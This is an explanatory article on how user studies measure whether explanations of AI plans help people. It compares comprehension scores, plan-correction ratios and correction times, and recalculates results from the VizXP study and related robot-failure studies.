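# Measuring whether explanations of AI plans help people: comprehension scores, plan correction and correction time

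## Plans, explanations of plans, and what it means for one to help

AI planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists warehouse automation, air traffic control, search and rescue, and healthcare among the uses of AI planning. A planner, the program that generates the plan, can produce a correct plan that still baffles the person who has to approve it or carry it out. Researchers have therefore written programs that explain plans. To find out whether an explanation helps, they ask participants questions about it, have them repair a faulty plan, and time the repair. These tests can produce different results for the same explanation, which complicates running or judging such a study.

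### A delivery problem

*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022), a study of visual explanations, used a simplified version of Logistics, a standard test problem in planning research. This version has two cities, each with two locations, one of them a hub. Two trucks and two airplanes are available to deliver one package.

In this example, the ordinary location in each city is called the depot. The package starts at depot 1 and has to reach depot 2. Truck 1 starts at depot 1, truck 2 starts at hub 2, and each hub has one airplane. A planning model describes the starting situation, the goal, and each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action is possible) and effects (what the action makes true or false). The actions for this problem are as follows.

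| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package into a vehicle | Package and vehicle are at the same location | Package is in the vehicle and no longer at the location |
| Unload the package | Package is in the vehicle | Package is at the vehicle's location and no longer in the vehicle |
| Drive a truck from X to Y | Truck is at X; X and Y are in the same city | Truck is at Y and no longer at X |
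| Fly an airplane from X to Y | Airplane is at X; X is a hub; Y is a hub | Airplane is at Y and no longer at X |

In their textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write this with sets. If *s* is the set of facts true in a situation, an action *a* is possible when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, that is, when all its preconditions are among those facts. The action leads to a new situation, (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which removes the facts the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true. Flying airplane 1 from hub 1 to hub 2 removes "airplane 1 is at hub 1" and adds "airplane 1 is at hub 2".

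A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. For example, this valid plan has nine actions: load the package into truck 1, drive to hub 1, unload, load the package into airplane 1, fly to hub 2, unload, load the package into truck 2, drive to depot 2, unload. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, so this plan costs nine if every action costs one. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. The nine-action plan is optimal because only trucks can reach the depots and only airplanes can cross between the cities.

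Whether a plan is valid depends on the planning model, and a person's model may differ from the planner's. Suppose somebody does not know that airplanes fly only between hubs, so the two hub preconditions are missing from their model. They would sensibly plan to fly airplane 1 to depot 1, load the package, fly to depot 2 and unload. This four-action plan is valid and optimal in their model, but it fails at the first step in the planner's model because depot 1 is not a hub. The person has reasoned correctly from an incorrect model. Kumar and colleagues gave some of their participants a model with exactly this omission.

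### Explaining a plan by correcting a model

Early work on plan explanation mostly justified plans using the planner's own model, which is of little use to someone with a different model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed model reconciliation, in which the system instead tells the person where the two models differ. The system finds the smallest set of changes to the person's planning model that makes its plan optimal in that model.

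The procedure treats each model as a list of single facts, such as "flying has the precondition that the destination is a hub". One change adds or deletes one fact, and every change has to bring the person's model closer to the system's. A search program starts from the person's model and tries small sets of changes before larger ones. It stops when the system's plan has become optimal in the altered model. In symbols, if π is the system's plan and M̂ is the person's model after the explanation, the condition is

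cost(π, M̂) = the lowest cost of any valid plan in M̂.

The smallest set of changes that meets this condition is called a minimally complete explanation. Some researchers accept a weaker condition. *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the plan become "feasible or optimal" to the person, where feasible means valid.

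In the delivery problem, it matters whether the explanation has to make the plan valid or optimal in the person's model. Leaving out a precondition never makes a plan fail, so the nine-action plan is already valid in the mistaken person's model and would need no explanation if validity were the standard. But it looks wasteful next to their four-action plan, so if the standard is optimality, the search has to try adding the missing facts. Adding only "an airplane must take off from a hub" is not enough, because the person could still truck the package to hub 1 and fly it straight to depot 2, which takes six actions. Adding only "an airplane must land at a hub" is enough, because both airplanes start at hubs and can then never leave the hub network, so no plan takes fewer than nine actions. The smallest explanation is therefore that single fact, and it leaves the person with the harmless belief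 that airplanes may take off from anywhere.

Errors that an explanation leaves in a person's model of the robot can cause problems later. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch robot that must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Its tuck action does both. A person who knows none of this sees the tuck as a wasted step. If they are told that moving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan becomes optimal in their model. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, and still don't know that tucking lowers it, the plan looks wrong again. With a two-fact explanation (tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso), the plan still looks optimal whatever else they learn about the robot.

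All of this mathematics assumes, as Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge, that the person can plan as well as the planner can. User studies are needed because real readers may be unable to work out how a new precondition affects a nine-step plan, and an explanation that is complete by the formula would then not help them.

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" by comparing the plan with an alternative the person has in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions about plans in three scenarios and classed 89.9% of them as contrastive. The sample was small, with 15 participants asking about eleven questions each. Their program turns the person's alternative into a constraint, has the planner solve the problem again under that constraint, and shows the two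 plans side by side. Sreedharan and colleagues consider model reconciliation contrastive too. There, the person need not name an alternative, because it is any plan that the person's model allows, such as the four-action delivery.

### Four meanings of "help"

Imagine that a participant who believes in the four-action delivery now reads "an airplane may land only at a hub". The explanation could help in any of these senses:

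- The participant likes it. They rate it as clear, or say that they trust the planner more.
- They can answer questions about it, for instance whether airplane 1 may fly to depot 1.
- They can act on it, and turn their four-action plan into a valid one.
- They act faster than they would have done with another explanation.

Liking is a self-reported benefit, since the evidence for it is what participants say about the explanation or about themselves. Answering, acting and speed are tested benefits, because researchers observe them directly and can check answers and repaired plans against a standard that does not depend on participants' opinions. Studies use the word "understanding" for both kinds of benefit, so readers have to check how each study measured it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations raised perceived understanding, meaning how well participants thought they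 understood, from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) asked participants how well they understood which inputs mattered to an AI system, but also had them name the three most important inputs and scored their answers against a computed ranking.

Reviewers of the wider field draw similar distinctions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separately defines trust, correct interpretation of the explanation, task performance and efficiency (meaning speed). *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), drawing on Kim and colleagues' review of 73 papers, describes trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as "related but not interchangeable outcomes", and mentions an experiment in which people preferred the interface they did worse with.

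### The three measures

To study plan explanations, researchers need a known error to explain. They usually create one by giving participants a deliberately wrong planning model, called the assigned model, such as the delivery problem without its hub preconditions. Participants then build a plan as a screening task, and only the *N* whose plans are valid in the assigned model see the explanation. Researchers use three measures to cover the three kinds of benefit they test.

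The **comprehension score** is the number of points a participant earns on questions about the explanation or the plan. With one point per correct answer and *cᵢ* correct answers from participant *i*, the score for a group is the mean:

comprehension score = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c_N*) / *N*

The **correction ratio** is the share of participants past the screening task who then turn their faulty plan into a valid one. If *K* of them succeed,

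correction ratio = *K* / *N*

The standard here is validity in the system's model, as Kumar and colleagues apply it. A ten-action delivery plan with a needless detour still succeeds, while a plan that omits only the last unloading fails.

The **correction time** is the time a participant takes to correct the plan, usually averaged only over those who succeed. Writing *tᵢ* for the time of a successful participant,

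correction time = (sum of *tᵢ* over the *K* who succeed) / *K*

Suppose ten people pass the screening task and answer seven questions each, giving 52 correct answers in total. Six of them then repair their plans, in 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 minutes. The average comprehension score is 5.2 out of 7, the correction ratio is 0.6 and the average correction time is 4 minutes. The correction time covers only the six people who repaired their plans, while the other two measures cover all ten. No formula relates the three measures, and in the study by Kumar and colleagues, pictures led to a statistically significant improvement on the questions but not on the repairs.

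### What studies usually measure

Only a minority of studies of explanations use tests of this kind. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers on interfaces that present AI explanations, from a search that ran from June to December 2024. Most of the papers concern machine-learning systems rather than planners, so the review describes common practice in the wider field. Trust was the most common outcome, with 33 papers, followed by understandability (30), usability (24) and satisfaction (20). Usefulness and workload had 15 papers each, and perceived effectiveness and task performance had 14 each.

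Task performance thus appears in about one paper in ten, and trust more than twice as often (both calculations). These counts are approximate, since another table in the same review gives 28 papers for trust. Understandability is harder to classify because researchers can test it or ask participants to rate it, and the count of 30 papers doesn't show how often they tested it.

Researchers seem to measure trust in AI mostly by asking people about it rather than by testing them. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 used surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Researchers can score trust against the facts by measuring trust calibration, which is whether people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI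 across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists trust calibration separately from self-reported trust. The two should be separate, because an explanation that makes people trust a bad plan raises their trust but harms them.

Studies measure speed even less often. The fourteen most common outcomes that Cappuccio and colleagues tabulate do not include it by name, though some researchers may have counted it as task performance. The healthcare review does list it separately. A count of the studies listed there gives 12 that measured how fast people did a task and 23 that measured how well they did it.

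## A study in which comprehension and correction gave different answers

The delivery problem comes from a study by Kumar and colleagues, published in June 2022 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). They asked the same people to answer questions and to repair a plan. Pictures significantly improved the answers but not the repairs, which surprised the researchers because they had chosen both tests to measure comprehension of the explanation.

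The study was also large for its field. Kumar and colleagues recruited 200 people, whereas two earlier user studies of plan explanations that they cite had 6 and 39 participants.

### What the pictures added

Programs that explain plans by model reconciliation usually produce text, often in the formal notation that planners read. Kumar and colleagues suspected that novices would misunderstand it. They drew on the multimedia learning principle from educational psychology, which holds that people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone. In research they cite from 2016, students answered around 65% of questions correctly after studying words with pictures, and less than 40% after studying words alone. They also cite similar results for people assembling objects, a task closer to repairing a plan. Kumar and colleagues predicted that participants would do significantly better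 with pictures.

Their system, VizXP, has two linked displays. One is a map that shows cities and locations as circles, shows the trucks, airplanes and package as icons, and animates their movements. The other lists the actions in the participant's plan and draws each action's preconditions as lines flowing into it. The preconditions that the explanation concerns are red if wrong, yellow if required but missing, and green if required and present. Kumar and colleagues expected the map to be better for showing errors about the starting situation and the list to be better for showing errors about the actions.

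The four-action plan from the delivery problem begins by flying airplane 1 to depot 1. The list would mark the missing condition on that flight. The map follows the system's planning model, in which an action has no effect if its preconditions aren't met, so the airplane would stay at hub 1 and the remaining three actions would fail too.

The VizXP screen also contained the written explanation. On his web page, Kumar describes the comparison as visualization and text together against text alone. The study therefore measured what pictures add to a written explanation, and it cannot show how well pictures would work without one.

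### The two planted errors

Kumar and colleagues prepared two assigned models, each with one error:

- **A missing precondition.** Participants did not learn that airplanes fly only between hubs. Correcting this takes what the study calls a domain-based explanation, one about how actions work.
- **A wrong starting location.** Participants learned that the package started somewhere other than its true location. Correcting this takes a problem-based explanation, one about the starting situation or the goal.

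The first error, a missing precondition, concerns a rule that would hold in any delivery problem of this type, while the second, a wrong starting location, concerns only this problem. The wrong location makes every participant's plan fail in the system's model, because the participant tries to load the package where it isn't. A plan made without knowing the precondition may still be valid. Participants who happened to send the package by truck to the hub, and then by air to the other hub, had nothing to correct. The paper does not report how many people did this.

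Two errors and two kinds of explanation made four scenarios. Kumar and colleagues assigned 50 people at random to each.

### What participants did

The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for online studies. They went through these steps:

1. They gave their demographic details and educational background.
2. They took tutorials on planning, on the delivery problem and on the plan editor.
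3. They read the assigned model and built a plan for it, which was the screening task. A button let them test the plan and see which actions failed. Those in the VizXP group already had the pictures at this stage, so that they would know the display before they had to learn from it. The text group saw a list of steps with the incorrect ones marked.
4. Those who passed learned that their information had contained errors, and received the explanation as text or through VizXP.
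5. They answered seven questions about the explanation.
6. They returned to the plan editor to correct their plan, this time without the button that tests it.
7. Everyone, including those who had failed the screening task, rated how usable the system was.

Neither version of the paper reports the usability ratings. Participants earned one bonus for passing the screening task and another for correcting their plan, but the paper mentions no bonus for answering the comprehension questions. Low effort is therefore unlikely to explain the weaker result for plan correction.

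The VizXP group worked with pictures from the screening task onward, so the two groups differed in more than the explanation they received. The study compares two interfaces, each used both to build a plan and to explain the plan's faults.

### The published results

Kumar and colleagues excluded participants who failed the screening task or the attention checks. They analyzed data from the remaining 170 people, 87 with VizXP and 83 with text.

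| Participants | Explanation | Number | Comprehension score (out of 7) | Correction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | VizXP | 87 | 5.402 | 70.1% |
| All | Text | 83 | 4.759 | 62.7% |
| Missing precondition | VizXP | 44 | 5.091 | 68.1% |
| Missing precondition | Text | 40 | 4.475 | 62.5% |
| Wrong starting location | VizXP | 43 | 5.720 | 72.1% |
| Wrong starting location | Text | 43 | 5.023 | 62.8% |
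| Computer science background | VizXP | 30 | 5.400 | 80.0% |
| Computer science background | Text | 41 | 4.340 | 58.5% |

The VizXP group answered 0.64 more questions correctly on average (a calculated figure). Kumar and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the participants by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The difference was statistically significant by their threshold of p < 0.05. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect, was 0.0223.

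With VizXP, 61 of 87 people succeeded at the repairs, compared with 52 of 83 with text (counts calculated from the published ratios). A two-proportion z-test comparing these success rates gave p = 0.303. Both comprehension and repair results favored the pictures, but only the comprehension result was statistically significant.

The advantage of pictures was similar for the two errors. It was 0.62 points on the questions and 5.6 percentage points on the repairs for the missing precondition, and 0.70 points and 9.3 percentage points for the wrong starting location (all calculations). Kumar and colleagues concluded that VizXP worked equally well for both. The type of error affected question scores about as much as the pictures did. People with the missing precondition scored lower than people with the wrong starting location, by 0.63 points with VizXP and 0.55 with text (calculations). A rule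 about every flight may be harder to absorb than the location of one package. The questions about the rule may also have been harder, but the paper does not print them.

The differences were largest among participants with a computer science background. With VizXP, they scored more than a point higher on the questions than with text, and 80.0% repaired their plans, compared with 58.5% with text. The published paper gives no p-value for the difference in repair rates, but calculating it with the z-test used for the whole sample gives 0.056, just short of significance.

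Kumar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the larger difference in this subgroup. Some people without the background may not have understood the planning problem well enough for a better explanation to help them, and computer scientists may be more used to diagrams that look like graphs. Subtracting the computer scientists from the totals gives the results for everyone else, which the paper does not report:

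| Participants without a computer science background (calculated) | Number | Comprehension score (out of 7) | Correction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizXP | 57 | 5.40 | 64.9% |
| Text | 42 | 5.17 | 66.7% |

Among these 99 people, those who saw pictures scored about a quarter of a question higher than those who read text, but were no more likely to repair their plans. Most of the study's overall effect therefore comes from the 71 computer scientists, particularly the poor results of those in the text group. They scored lower on the questions than the other text readers, and fewer of them repaired their plans. Neither suggested reason explains this. If people without the background had understood the problem less well, they should have done worse than the computer scientists in the text group, but they did better. Familiarity with diagrams could help computer scientists who see diagrams, but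 it would not make them worse at reading text. The subgroups are small, so chance is a real possibility. Computer scientists also made up a larger share of the text group, 49% against 34% (calculations), so an unusually weak set of them would lower the text average.

### The earlier version and its third measure

An earlier version of the paper by Kumar and colleagues, with a 2021 copyright line, also reports correction time. People who repaired their plans took 203.35 seconds on average with VizXP and 251.05 seconds with text, a difference of about 48 seconds, or 19% (calculated from these averages). VizXP was also faster for each type of error and among computer scientists. The overall difference among the 112 people who succeeded was not significant (p = 0.4839). One of the three measures in this version gave a significant result.

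The published paper drops correction time without giving a reason. Its results section still refers to "our three measures", but the table below that phrase has only two.

The versions also differ in other figures:

| | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 169 (86 VizXP, 83 text) | 170 (87 VizXP, 83 text) |
| Correction ratio | 69.8% against 62.7% | 70.1% against 62.7% |
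| p-value for correction ratio | 0.4147 | 0.303 |
| Comprehension score | 5.402 against 4.759 | 5.402 against 4.759 |
| p-value for comprehension score | 0.0222 | 0.0223 |
| Sample size printed with the comprehension test | 193 | 170 |
| Correction time | 203.35 against 251.05 seconds | not reported |

The published version includes one more participant than the earlier version. Comparing the subgroup counts shows that this person was a computer scientist in the VizXP group who had the missing precondition and repaired the plan. This is probably the participant whom the earlier version excluded for failing the attention checks.

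The p-value for the correction ratio fell from 0.4147 in the earlier version to 0.303 in the published version, mostly because the test changed. Recalculating both tests shows that the earlier version used a continuity correction, which makes the test more cautious, and the published version did not. Without that adjustment, the earlier data give p = 0.328, and the single extra success accounts for the rest of the drop. The difference is far from significant either way.

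The earlier version gives N = 193 for the comprehension test, which cannot be right because its analysis included only 169 people. The number looks like a misprint that didn't affect the result, because the published version gives the same test statistic with N = 170. The earlier version's comprehension scores also fit 87 people in the VizXP group rather than the 86 it lists. By calculation, 470 correct answers from 87 people give the reported average of 5.402, but no whole number of correct answers from 86 people does.

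Anyone who wants to use the effect sizes, for example to plan the size of a new study, should also recalculate them first. For correction time, the earlier version reports an ε² of 1, which would mean that the type of explanation accounted for all the variation in the times. Recalculating with the usual formula, which divides the test statistic by *N* − 1, gives 0.004. For comprehension, both versions report 0.0371, but recalculating with the same formula gives 0.031.

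### How the researchers explained the disagreement

Kumar and colleagues offer three reasons why the correction ratio did not improve significantly when the comprehension score did:

- Some participants may have passed the screening task by trial and error, using the test button, without understanding the planning problem well.
- The study may have had too few participants, since the same correction ratios in a larger sample would eventually become significant.
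- Some participants may have understood the explanation and then made typos, because 11 people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but failed to correct their plans.

Later sections test each of these reasons.

Kumar and colleagues infer from the 11 high scorers that the comprehension score is probably the more accurate measure of how well people understood the explanation. They made this inference after seeing the results, and it favors the measure that supported their prediction, so it needs independent evidence. It also shapes the abstract, which reports that users understood explanations better with VizXP but does not mention the correction ratio, so someone who read only the abstract would not learn that the two measures disagreed.

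Later work by the study's second author continued to rely on comprehension questions, along with satisfaction ratings. Vasileiou's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Decision-Making* (2025), cites high comprehension and satisfaction in several human-subject studies as evidence that the explanations work. Its abstract does not mention plan correction. One chapter is about dialectical reconciliation, in which a person can question the system instead of receiving a single explanation. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) reports that participants who could ask questions scored significantly higher on comprehension than those who received one explanation. Those who asked several questions had the highest comprehension and satisfaction scores.

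## Giving participants an error to correct and judging the repair

Model reconciliation requires the person's planning model as an input, and Kumar and colleagues say that obtaining this model in practice is an open problem. User studies avoid this problem by assigning participants a model.

### Planting the error

The planted error should make a tempting plan valid in the assigned model but not in the true one. Researchers can then keep only the participants whose plans work in the assigned model and fail in the true one. Someone whose plan fails in the assigned model may have misread it, in which case the explanation would correct a belief they don't hold. Someone whose plan also works in the true model, as the nine-action delivery plan does, has nothing to repair. A plan that works only because of the planted error is also better evidence that the participant believed the error.

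When researchers plant an error, every participant needs the same explanation, and researchers can judge every repair by the same standard. People's own misconceptions differ, so researchers would have to discover each one and write a separate explanation for it. Planting an error also lets researchers choose its type, as Kumar and colleagues did when they compared a missing precondition with a wrong starting location.

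Planted errors are probably easier to correct than real ones. Participants have believed the false fact for only a few minutes and have no reason to defend it, and the researchers then tell them it was wrong. A dispatcher who has believed something about a truck for years might decide that the planner is mistaken, and might also hold several wrong beliefs at once. A high correction ratio in such a study may therefore not carry over to people at work.

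A study can also withhold a fact instead of falsifying it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) built a browser game in which people act on a robot's written request for help. "Expert" listeners see reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts, and "novice" listeners do the same task without it. The labels are invented words such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", so nobody can know them beforehand. The two designs may give different results, because people often notice when they lack a fact but have no such warning when they've been given a false one.

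The game also compares experts and novices on the same requests, a check that studies with assigned models usually lack. Experts succeeded on 76.9% of the 321 requests and novices on 60.1%, which confirms that the missing information mattered. Even with all the information, experts failed nearly a quarter of the time. Kumar and colleagues had no group that worked from the true model throughout, so their 70.1% success rate with pictures could be close to the best people can do in that plan editor, or well short of it.

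### A repair study with a control group

In the user study for *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, Vasileiou and colleagues planted an error about fuel. They wanted to know whether model reconciliation helps people with hybrid planning problems, in which quantities such as fuel change continuously during an action.

The problem has five cities, one truck and one package. The truck must take the package from city A to city E, and only city C has a fuel pump. In the true model, the truck burns 2 gallons a mile and stalls if it runs out between cities. In the model assigned to participants, it burns 1 gallon a mile. At that rate the truck can reach city E without refueling, so participants could make a shorter plan that would leave the truck stranded in the true model. The shortest valid plan in the true model goes through city C to refuel.

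Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people on Prolific, all with at least some undergraduate education, and put 50 in each group. Everyone built a first plan in a visual editor with a button for testing it. The researchers then excluded people who failed this screening task and people whose plans already included the stop for fuel. The paper doesn't give separate numbers for the two exclusions.

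The explanation group watched their own plans run at the true fuel rate. The display marked failed actions in red and put a pulsing border around the fuel gauge when the truck stalled, and a written explanation appeared beside it. They answered questions about the explanation, then tried to correct their plans without the test button. The control group learned which of their actions were wrong, but not why, and also tried to correct their plans.

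| Group | Recruited | Kept after screening | Corrected their plan | Correction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 50 | 35 | 32 | 91% |
| Told only which actions were wrong | 50 | 37 | 9 | 24% |

By our calculation, the difference is 67 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50 to 84 points. The paper gives no significance test, but a two-proportion z-test we ran on these counts gives p < 0.0001.

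The control group matters because people can repair a plan without the explanation. They get a second attempt, and they know that the first one failed and where. In this problem they could also guess. Only one city has a fuel pump, so a person who learns that the direct drive is wrong might try stopping there without knowing the true fuel rate. The control group had all these advantages, and 24% of them succeeded. The success rate was 67 percentage points higher in the group that received the explanation, and this difference is the best estimate of what the explanation added. By this estimate, 76% of people would have failed without the explanation. Assuming that it made nobody worse, it enabled a calculated 89% or so of them to succeed.

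Vasileiou and colleagues told the control group which actions failed, so the measured benefit of the explanation does not include the benefit of knowing this. A planner can report failed actions just by running the plan, without model reconciliation.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The paper presents the control group as an additional experiment and doesn't say whether the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. It says both groups had the same tasks, but gives no comprehension score for the control group. If these participants skipped the comprehension questions, the explanation group had extra practice, because one question asked what corrections their plan needed. The researchers also wrote the explanation's text by hand, so the result supports telling people about the difference between the models but doesn't show that automatically generated wording would work as well.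 It also doesn't show that model reconciliation is better than other kinds of explanation, since no group received another kind.

Kumar and colleagues gave both groups an explanation, so their study can compare pictures with text but cannot show how much either helped. The 24% from the fuel problem cannot replace a control group, because the chance of guessing a repair depends on the problem.

### How screening can bias the result

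Screening removed 28 of the 100 people in the fuel study. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favored people who are good at planning, but they argue that the effect was small. Everyone could use the test button to find their errors before submitting a plan, and the control group did far worse even though a similar number of its members passed the screening. The control group's result supports the comparison between the groups, but it doesn't show that 91% of a less selected group would succeed.

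If the screening task has a test button, participants can pass it without understanding the preconditions, by changing whichever action appears in red and testing again until nothing is red. The repair stage has no test button, so these participants get stuck whichever explanation they receive. Their results would make two explanations look more alike than they are. Kumar and colleagues give this as the first reason for their weak correction result.

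To see how common trial and error would have to be to hide a significant difference, suppose the same share of each group passed that way and none of these people could repair a plan. If the share was about a fifth, removing them leaves 61 successes among 70 people with VizXP and 52 among 66 with text, which is still not a significant difference (p = 0.19). The difference becomes significant once 24 people with VizXP and 23 with text are removed, or 47 of the 57 people who failed to repair their plans. But 11 of those 57 had answered at least six of the seven questions correctly, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the problem that badly. Trial and error may have weakened the result, but it probably doesn't account for all of it. Researchers could check directly by recording how often each participant presses the button, or by asking for a second plan without it.

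Kumar and colleagues also screened each group with its own interface. They assigned 100 people to VizXP and 100 to text, then excluded 13 from the VizXP group and 17 from the text group. Random assignment makes groups comparable, but exclusions that depend on the interface can undo this. If pictures make planning easier, some people who would have failed the screening task with text will pass it with pictures. The VizXP group would then contain more weak planners, which would lower its correction ratio for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Pictures that confused people would have the opposite effect.

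One way to preserve the random assignment is to count everyone assigned and treat the excluded people as failures. VizXP then has 61 successes out of 100 and text has 52. The difference rises from about 7 points to 9, and the p-value falls from 0.303 to 0.20 (all calculated figures), which is still not significant.

These figures reflect several abilities at once, because they count people who couldn't build a first plan, or who failed the attention checks, as having failed to use an explanation they never received. They are useful to someone choosing an interface for the whole job of planning and repair. Someone interested only in the explanation can use them to check the published ratios. A study should report both the figures and the ratios.

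A better design would screen everyone in the same plain editor and then randomly assign those who pass to groups. A practice problem after the assignment could still teach the VizXP group to use the display, as long as nobody was excluded for failing it. In the fuel study, both groups used the same visual editor for the screening task, and similar numbers of participants remained in each group.

### Naming the fix for a robot's failure

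Studies of robot failures test repair without an assigned model. A robot stops mid-task, and someone without robotics expertise has to work out why and how to get it moving again. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) used a simulated robot that moves objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons, such as an object being hidden or too far away, and each reason had one correct fix.

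Participants first saw six failures without explanation and named the cause and the fix for each. They then did the same for twelve new failures, with the type of explanation depending on their group. One group still got no explanation. Another was told only which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"). A third was also told the reason, in this case that the object was hidden from view. Two more groups each got one of these explanations plus the last action the robot had completed. The researchers measured how much each person improved between the two stages.

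People were better at naming the cause when given the reason than when given no explanation (p = 0.0012) or told only which action failed (p = 0.014). For naming the fix, the paper reports a significant advantage only over no explanation (p = 0.007). *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) had compared the same two kinds of explanation on a similar robot task and found that giving the reason improved people's choice of fix over both alternatives.

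Das and colleagues then tested explanations written by a program, with 41 people. Compared with no explanation, these clearly improved how well people named the cause (p = 0.0005), but the improvement in naming the fix fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, used more detailed descriptions, such as a credit card lying underneath a newspaper, and similarly found that fixes were sometimes harder to identify than causes. For failures with a single spatial cause, only their best explanations, which used an error-free description of the scene and left out irrelevant facts, improved the choice of fix.

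This resembles the VizXP result, where pictures improved participants' answers more clearly than their repairs. But participants in the robot studies only had to name a fix, not edit a plan, so mistakes in using an editor cannot explain why naming the fix was harder. Working out how to fix a problem seems to be a separate step from understanding its cause, and an explanation can help with one more than the other.

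The robot studies also excluded people, but more safely, because the exclusions were based on a first stage that everyone did without an explanation. They therefore could not depend on which explanation a person would receive. Das and colleagues removed 10 of 80 participants for getting everything right in this stage, since the study was about non-experts. Das and Chernova removed 3 of 93 for the same reason.

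Later robot research has not always tested people's repairs. In *REX* (2024), the robot does the repair itself in a written story, and participants rate their trust and satisfaction. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) applies model reconciliation to a robot's failures. It reports that its explanations were 78% to 100% accurate in varied tests but leaves a user study to future work, and readers may lack the knowledge to use even an accurate explanation. Ekpo and colleagues, in contrast, score what people do. They also tested requests written by three large language models, and experts succeeded in 73.9% of those trials and novices in 57.5%.

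### Rules for scoring a repair

Studies of repair give people different tasks and define success differently. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people worked with a real robot to fill a shelf, and the robot asked for help when it couldn't pick up, carry or place an object.

| Study | What participants did | Problems per person | Feedback during the scored task | Scoring |
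|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Corrected a plan | 1 | None | Valid or not |
| Kumar and colleagues | Corrected a plan | 1 | None | Valid or not |
| Das and colleagues | Named cause and fix | 6, then 12 | Accuracy after each of the 12 | Partial credit |
| Das and Chernova | Named cause and fix | 16, then 16 | None reported | Partial credit |
| Khanna and colleagues | Helped a real robot | 9 planned failures | Robot repeated its request | Resolved or not |
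| Ekpo and colleagues | Acted in a game | 6 in the original version | Could keep trying up to a limit | Goal reached or not |

In both planning studies, any valid plan counts as a success, even a wasteful one. This criterion works for errors that make a plan fail, such as the wrong fuel rate, but not for errors that only make a plan longer than necessary. If participants wrongly believed that every package had to be weighed before loading, their plans would contain an extra action but would still work, so every participant would count as a success before reading the explanation. For this kind of error, a repair must be optimal, or at least shorter than the original plan, to count as a success.

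Feedback affects how to interpret a successful repair. A test button lets people search for a valid plan by trial and error, as in the screening task, but without one, a single forgotten action at the end counts the same as a complete failure to understand. Ekpo and colleagues compromised by limiting the number of attempts, for example to four tries at connecting two robot parts. Das and colleagues told participants their accuracy after each explained failure. Because each cause had only one fix, people could gradually learn which fix went with which cause. The group without explanations received the same feedback, so comparisons with that group account for this learning, but the improvement within any one group does not.

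Giving each participant several problems reduces the effect of luck on their score. In *SHRIMP* (2026), where people revised a robot's plan by typing instructions, six participants said that similar instructions had produced different plans. Sometimes an instruction failed even though a similar one had worked earlier, because the system had put the robot's movements in a different order. A researcher who gave such a person only one trial would have judged them competent or not depending on which plan the system happened to produce.

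But people also improve with practice, and 22 participants in the same study said they felt more proficient as the trials went on. Das and Chernova found that every group, including the one without explanations, improved strongly on failures with more than one cause. They suspect that the later examples were easier to see. A first stage without explanations therefore can't replace a control group. When a study uses several problems, each person's answers are also related, so 50 people with six trials each can't be treated as 300 independent participants.

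Partial credit can distinguish a nearly correct repair from a hopeless one, but the formula matters. When a robot's failure has several causes or fixes, a person may choose some of the right answers, along with some wrong ones. Precision is the share of the chosen answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the person chose. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

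If two of six possible answers are right and a participant chooses all six, recall is 1, precision is one third, and F1 is 0.5. Das and Chernova used F1 for most failures, but used recall for failures with several spatial causes because they considered a missed cause more serious than an extra one. Recall alone gives full marks to anyone who chooses every answer, so researchers who use it need to limit the number of choices or count the wrong ones separately. For plans, researchers could give credit for correcting the step affected by the planted error and report the plan's overall validity separately.

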